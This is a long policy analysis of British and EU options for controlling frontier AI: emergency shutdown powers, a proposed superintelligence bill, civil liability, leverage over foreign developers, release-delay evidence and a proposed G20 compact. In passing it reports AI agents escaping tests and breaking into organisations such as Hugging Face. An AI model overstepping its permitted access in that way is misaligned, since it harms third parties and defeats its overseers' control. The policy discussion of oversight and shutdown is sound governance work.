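Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords after the summer's incidents. He called them a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office said that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). Neither version appears to be in the bill.

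The government's answer is correct but does not address the narrower proposal, because closing a British data centre could stop an attack running from it even though it would not turn off AI. The stronger objections are practical. A data centre may serve thousands of customers, so a shutdown meant to protect hospitals could cut off a hospital's records. The minister could avoid this by switching off only the dangerous system, but the operator may not know which customer is running it. The shutdown equipment would also be a new target, because an attacker who gained control of it could close the data centre without using AI.

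The court challenge is also hard to reconcile with an emergency, because a minister could hardly wait for a hearing if an agent were attacking the electricity grid. By comparison, AISI's staff stopped their own misbehaving agents within an hour of an alert. A power to act immediately for 48 hours, with a judge reviewing any extension, seems a better compromise. Ministers would also need people who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm, probably from AISI and the NCSC.

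Another approach is to make the developer responsible for shutting down its model. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a panel advising California's governor has recommended that developers of large systems show they can shut their models down in an emergency. State officials would order the shutdown if a company refused to act. This is more precise than closing a building, because the developer knows where its model is running.

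The Commons business committee's proposed regulator would also deal with developers directly. According to the Society for Computers & Law, it could pause training and testing and suspend services whose risks a company cannot control, so it could act before a situation became catastrophic. If the regulator had had authority over OpenAI in July, it could have kept the company's tests suspended until someone had checked the repairs to the software store.

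### The superintelligence bill

Sobel's second proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit the most dangerous systems. ControlAI drafted the bill, and Sobel introduced it in the Commons on 8 September. ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

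Nobody can easily test for that ability, and by the time a system demonstrated it, a ban would probably be too late. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources**, which must include computing power. The Home Secretary could require major suppliers to keep a register of who uses their computing power, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Every supplier would have to report suspected offences.
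- **Skills**, meaning a system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the training data.
- **Accelerants**, which must include automated AI research. Deliberately working towards AI that carries out a substantial part of AI research with little human approval would be an offence.

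The penalties are far heavier than the EU's. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would have to order that the model's weights be forfeited and, in most cases, destroyed.

The Home Secretary could also act before any conviction. A suspension notice could stop an activity if the minister reasonably believed that someone had broken or was likely to break the law and that continuing the activity would risk contributing to superintelligence. The minister could issue an emergency direction without any breach, for example if a system's hacking ability approached a level that posed a material risk to national security. Each direction could last up to six months, and the minister would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it.

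The rules on skills deal with something measurable. A network test like AISI's can show that a model's hacking has improved, whereas no test can show how close it is to overpowering the army. But these rules cover much more than superintelligence. ControlAI's draft treats deliberately making a material improvement in one of these skills as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A London security company that trained an agent to find weaknesses in hospital networks could therefore commit an offence punishable by life imprisonment, unless a person meaningfully directed the agent's work. Parliament would surely want an exception for defensive research, though developers of more dangerous systems could then argue that it covered them too.

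The ban on automated research would have immediate effects too, because AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. A laboratory in Britain could comply with the draft by having a person approve the goals and methods before each major stage. That might be a reasonable safeguard, but it would slow the work in Britain while competitors abroad carried on.

On the day the bill was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

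The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. There is no public sign that MPs debated it that day or that it has advanced since. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that backbench bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time. If the time for debate runs out before a bill's turn comes, a single MP can stop it that day by objecting. The parliamentary session probably has about a year left, so the bill could still return, but it has little chance of becoming law without government support.

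### What each power can reach

A power to stop a model works only if whoever receives the order controls it. The EU's power and the three British proposals differ considerably in who could be ordered to do what.

| Power | Hosted model sold to local customers | Local data centre | Model run abroad without local customers | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU restriction or withdrawal | Yes, through the provider | Not directly | No | Can stop the provider supplying more copies |
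| UK shutdown amendment | Only if the model runs in the UK | Yes | No | Only copies in UK data centres |
| UK committee's regulator | Yes, by suspending the service | Training and testing there | Doubtful | Very little |
| UK superintelligence bill | Only if a substantial part of the activity is in the UK | Yes | No, if the activity is wholly abroad | Only copies that someone operates in the UK |

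Hosted models are the easiest to stop. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic suspended them worldwide without anyone closing a data centre. A British or European order would not need to cut off customers worldwide, because a provider can estimate a customer's location from billing details and internet addresses far more easily than it can verify nationality. Some customers would disguise their location, but hospitals and banks probably wouldn't.

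Controlling a data centre helps to stop a model only while the model is running there. A company that runs a model in both London and Dublin can send its customers' requests to Dublin within minutes. If an operator shut down a British data centre during an attack, any software the agent had already installed on other companies' machines would continue to run.

Most of the attacks disclosed in 2026 came from models run by American companies themselves. A British switch would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, nor would an Australian one have protected the public health portal. When a model is run abroad, the victim's government can block traffic and ask the developer to stop the run. Nation.Cymru reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, has argued that no single country can legislate for frontier development in the United States and China. The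 main exception for Britain is Google DeepMind, headquartered in London. Under ControlAI's draft, an activity counts as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work is done in the UK, so the company could be covered even if its chips were abroad.

A model is hardest to stop once others have copied its weights. At one byte per parameter, the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take up about 500 gigabytes. A single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a criminal group could run the model in an office. The Commission could order the original provider to remove its download page, and a court could order businesses to delete their copies, but neither order would help find a server whose owner wanted to keep the model.

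### Civil liability

Even if no regulator acts, a company may have to compensate people harmed by its model. Civil liability gives the company a reason to take precautions that no rule requires, and it can apply to tests as well as products. A provider that expected to pay for damage caused by an escaped agent would probably check its internet connections more carefully.

The ninth gap the committee identified is inadequate liability and redress in the UK. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the human rights committee that existing liability laws treat AI no differently from other statistical methods. This leaves victims with problems that are much worse when AI is involved. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, but the best evidence is in the company's logs and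 training records. English courts also rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which many cyberattacks cause.

British consumer law also makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers injury and damage to private property, so a company like Hugging Face would gain nothing from it. It is also unclear whether software counts as a product when supplied on its own, for example as a download.

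The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. A model provider can also be liable when its model is a defective component of someone else's product. If hospital software misread a scan because of a fault in the AI model it uses, the patient could sue both the software company and the model provider.

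However, the directive has large exclusions. Only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or the loss of data not used for work at all. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company whose servers an agent broke into would have to rely on any contract it had with the provider, or on the ordinary law of a member state. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU therefore has no common rules designed to compensate companies that a provider's agents attack, although it does have common rules for fining careless providers.

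Liability also works badly for the largest risks. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that a company can pay for harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €1 trillion in damage, and its provider has €50 billion in assets. The expected damage is €1 billion, so society would benefit from spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the provider can lose no more than €50 billion, so its own expected loss is only €50 million and it has less incentive to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though an insurer's assets are limited too.

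Liability suits smaller harms better, provided the victims know whom to sue. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed until the company told them. A duty to notify victims and keep the logs would therefore help many potential claimants more than a change in the standard of proof. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. If Parliament allowed victims to sue for a breach of that duty, a company that ignored repeated warnings before an escape would find it much harder to argue that it owed no duty to strangers.

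## Applying the rules to companies based abroad

Companies headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes these companies as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach, which is true of the work they do abroad. But a country can regulate what a foreign company sells to its residents, as it does with cars and medicines, provided the company has business or assets there that it doesn't want to lose.

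### What gives a government a hold

| Source of influence | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Market | About 450 million people under one law | Nearly 70 million people |
| Local staff and assets | Offices, local revenue and a compulsory representative | Google DeepMind's headquarters, other companies' offices and local revenue |
| Public contracts | Mostly in the hands of 27 national governments | Central government and the NHS can set conditions when they buy |
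| Data centres | Few of the chips that train leading models | Few of those chips; a bill would regulate data centres' security |
| Testing expertise | The AI Office, which is still recruiting | AISI, with more than 100 technical specialists |
| Agreements with other states | Rules that already apply in 27 countries | The G20 presidency in 2027 and links with other countries' AI institutes |

The market a company sells into probably matters most in getting companies based abroad to follow the rules. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that an EU regulation binds private companies directly, without each member state passing its own law. The paper links the AI Act's reach beyond Europe to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow EU rules elsewhere because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. British customers may therefore benefit somewhat from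 the EU's safety duties without a British law. But providers send their reports to the EU, and an EU order to restrict a model would not apply in the UK.

An invented example shows why the size of the market matters. Suppose a provider earns £1 billion a year in Britain and £10 billion elsewhere, a new model will raise its sales by 10 per cent, and a British test delays the launch by four weeks. The provider loses about £8 million in sales if it delays the launch only in Britain, and about £85 million if it delays it everywhere. Both losses are much smaller than the £1 billion a year it would give up by leaving Britain. But if it earned only £50 million a year in Britain, delaying the launch everywhere would cost about £77 million, more than leaving would. Launching elsewhere first would cost it less than either, so a testing duty is more likely to make British customers wait for some models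 than to make providers leave.

American courts generally won't enforce another country's fines, so an authority can usually collect a fine only from assets the company holds in the authority's own territory. Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. Britain has no such requirement, although a new law could easily include one.

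A government can set conditions in its contracts without legislation. The British state is already a large customer for AI. According to *AI Report Card Update!* (Davé, 2026), a third of NHS chest X-rays now involve AI, though presumably through specialist tools rather than frontier models. A department could refuse to buy a frontier model that AISI had not tested. This condition would bind only companies that wanted the contract, and the department might need the model more than the provider needed the sale.

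Data centres offer less control, since a company can move its work to another country. Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, argues that Britain could narrow the gap with the United States and China by working on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. That would mainly give Britain an alternative supplier, which would help it negotiate but would not give it power over OpenAI.

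Britain's clearest advantage is in testing. The US government's equivalent of AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. Developers that cooperate with AISI therefore get valuable testing in return. The Commons committee thinks Britain could use this expertise to build an export industry in checking AI systems, and gain influence over how companies develop them. But this depends on developers giving AISI access to their models, and the interruption to its access in September showed that a good reputation doesn't guarantee that.

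### Would a legal duty cost Britain access?

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, suggested in a speech on 5 December that developers must allow independent testing of their models. The next day the BBC asked Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, whether the law could force them to. He replied that a legal step that lost Britain access to frontier models would be "counterproductive", given the competition between the United States and China. According to Nation.Cymru, he added that regulating with "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the companies and no regulation. He preferred to prepare for the risks, work with partners and develop British AI firms.

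Reynolds is right that a British law could not stop a training run in California. A testing duty would aim only to find out what a model can do before a company sells it in Britain.

His warning about access is harder to assess because he could have meant either that a provider might withdraw its products from British customers or that it might stop giving AISI access to unreleased models. A well-drafted duty would deal with the second problem for any company that stayed in the market, since the company could no longer sell a model without submitting it. The serious risks are that companies leave, or that the US government forbids them to comply.

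The Commons committee had published its case for legislation before Reynolds spoke. Its main counterargument is that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access either. It also argues that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trust the technology enough to adopt it. The figure estimates AI's effect on productivity. It doesn't measure how much of the gain depends on regulation, or how much Britain would lose if a model arrived late.

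Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain shouldn't need the laboratories' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Countries normally regulate foreign goods this way. Whether it would work for AI depends on how much the British market is worth to each company, which Harvey did not estimate.

The companies' statements about regulation give Reynolds limited support. Anthropic's representative told MPs in October that the rules should be mandatory, so it would be inconsistent for the company to leave because mandatory rules were introduced. Technology companies also told MPs and peers in February that they would welcome more consistent standards worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, at a session whose witnesses included executives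 from Meta and Microsoft. But a company that wants one international test could still object to a separate British one.

The companies have also accepted some outside checking at home. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia met US officials on 3 December. Under a pledge they signed in September, they agreed to appoint an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The source is a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. However, an auditor the company hires is much easier to accept than a foreign government body testing a version of its model without safeguards.

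Reynolds's argument therefore gets stronger as the proposed duty becomes more demanding. If Parliament only required a company to send a British regulator the safety report it already writes for the AI Office, complying would cost almost nothing, and a company that left Britain over it would probably have left anyway. But a duty to wait for AISI's approval could delay a worldwide launch. A British law could reduce the burden by accepting tests that a provider had already done for another government, as long as AISI could see the results and repeat any tests it doubted.

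### The study of delayed releases

The best available evidence on whether regulation delays models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

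In the study, companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, or roughly 41 and 26 releases. These add up to about the 68 cases in the study, so it seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

Most of the delays did not affect the best model available at the time. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on the model as soon as American developers could.

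The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases, or 82 per cent, mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, particularly how it applies to training on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the same distinction between data protection law and the AI Act.

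Such a study can show that a model was late, and often that the company gave a legal reason or that a regulator was asking questions at the time. This is limited evidence that regulation caused the delay, because the study cannot show when the company would have launched without the law. A company that isn't ready may blame the rules, and one that is worried about a regulator may not say so. GovAI is careful to describe regulation as the primary cause but not necessarily the only one. I have more confidence in the finding that data protection mattered than in the exact figure of 56.

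Britain had no law on frontier models during those eight years, yet companies still delayed or withheld 7 per cent of their releases there, so declining to pass an AI law did not guarantee prompt access. The EU's rate was four percentage points higher, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement of broadly similar data protection laws and slower guidance on how they applied. The AI Act did not cause the gap. Regulators may therefore improve access more by explaining their requirements early than governments do by promising not to legislate.

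Commentators have drawn broader conclusions than these cases support. A commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed European regulation for keeping OpenAI's video tool Sora out of both the EU and the UK, but the AI Act could not explain its absence from Britain. Smith, arguing against the new powers in the cyber security bill, cites the 7 per cent as evidence that regulation is already delaying British access. The delays came mainly from data protection rules, and delays have generally become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that was late in the EU or the UK.

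This doesn't refute Reynolds. The AI Act's model duties applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything, but that is weak evidence of how companies would act if they could be fined. No country in the study had the compulsory testing that Reynolds was asked about.

The study suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access to advanced AI models than European regulation. In June, American export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Britain lost access even though it had no law requiring model testing.

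### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration objects to foreign rules for American technology companies. Bloomberg reports that Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. In August 2025, he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

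A tariff threat affects the Commission's decision even if its legal case is good. A fine would affect only one AI company, but a tariff could hurt European carmakers that have nothing to do with AI, and their governments would complain to the Commission. The Commission might then prefer binding promises on containment to a large fine. That could be sensible in these cases anyway, but providers would notice if it happened every time.

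A White House official also said that the US would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). The regulator that the Commons committee wants would be such a body. American policy is less settled than this suggests. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that is divided at home but wants other countries to follow its lead.

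Britain may have responded to this pressure without being specifically threatened. Davé, writing for the law firm Lewis Silkin in February, suspected that a "Washington effect" explained the lack of British AI legislation, because American caution had made other governments less willing to intervene. This is a lawyer's impression, and ministers had other reasons to hesitate, including the dispute over copyright. But Davé's explanation fits Reynolds's reference to competition between the great powers.

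### AISI's letter of 29 November

To cover companies based abroad, the British government is seeking rules that several countries adopt together. Its immediate justification was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a four-page letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, which the Prime Minister's office published the next day.

They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes them as saying there is "no reliable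 evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

According to ITPro, AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. The length nearly triples in a year at the slower rate and grows more than fivefold at the faster one. These figures describe hacking tasks and cannot show whether AI will soon improve itself without people.

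The letter also had a political purpose. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* summarises Politico's reporting, in which a source said Burnham had asked AISI to set out its strongest concerns in time for his appearance before MPs. That doesn't make the concerns wrong, and the directors kept their caveats. The letter is advice to a prime minister and doesn't require any company to do anything.

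### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, the dates given in the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Each of his four proposed safeguards would need much more detail before a company could know whether it had complied:

| Safeguard | What it could require of a company | What the proposal leaves open |
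|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in | Monitoring, and a way to stop a model | Whether this covers training and internal use |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Reports to governments and the public | Which incidents, to whom and by when |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Access for outside testers | Who chooses the testers, and whether they can delay a release |
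| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | Measures against misuse | Almost everything a regulator would need to enforce it |

The third safeguard is close to the duty that Reynolds said could lead to Britain losing access. The government's position is consistent only if the risk comes from Britain acting alone. That view is reasonable, because a company can leave one medium-sized market far more easily than the whole G20.

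AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December, and 10 Downing Street has offered its expertise to other countries. With standards, two governments could compare test results even without a treaty. A company would have to follow the standards only if it promised to, or if a contract or law required it to.

Little else about the compact is settled. Politico's sources describe two stages, according to enikos.gr. The first would be standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves, and the second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Lord Clement-Jones said the four principles needed a lot of work. An unnamed Labour MP called the approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted.

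The timetable is also awkward. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until November 2027. But Politico's sources expect no separate session on technology in Miami, and a former British G20 negotiator expects detailed discussions to begin only in 2027. If AISI's faster doubling time holds, by the time leaders meet in Manchester, models will be able to complete hacking tasks about five times as long as those they can complete today.

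*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. His supporters see Gordon Brown's role in the 2008 financial crisis as the precedent. After the G20 met in London in 2009, governments set up the Financial Stability Board, whose recommendations are not legally binding but have shaped banking rules in many countries. The recommendations had an effect because national regulators already had the power to impose them on banks. Britain has no regulator with comparable powers over frontier AI developers, so it would still need a domestic law even with a successful international agreement.

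American support looks unlikely for now. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. British officials have therefore discussed a "coalition of the willing", which could begin without the United States or China.

### The committee's convention and the royal principles

The Commons committee wants a stronger instrument, an international convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. A convention would bind the states that ratified it, but under UK law it would create no duties for companies until Parliament passed a law to implement it. The committee therefore proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill alongside the convention, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Ministers tend to present international agreement as the alternative to such a bill.

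The Dumfries House Principles are at the other extreme. King Charles launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. They state that developers and the organisations deploying AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not designed to shape future regulation. A victim could quote them in a complaint but could not sue a company for ignoring them.

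A convention that the United States and China did not join could still apply to their companies when they sell in the countries that did. If Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan all required the same independent test, a provider could pass it once and sell in all four markets, but would lose customers in each if it refused. The US government could still forbid its companies to hand over their models. LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation* quotes Reynolds saying that the Americans "would have to be part of" any pause in frontier development, but other countries could agree without them on what companies may sell in their markets.
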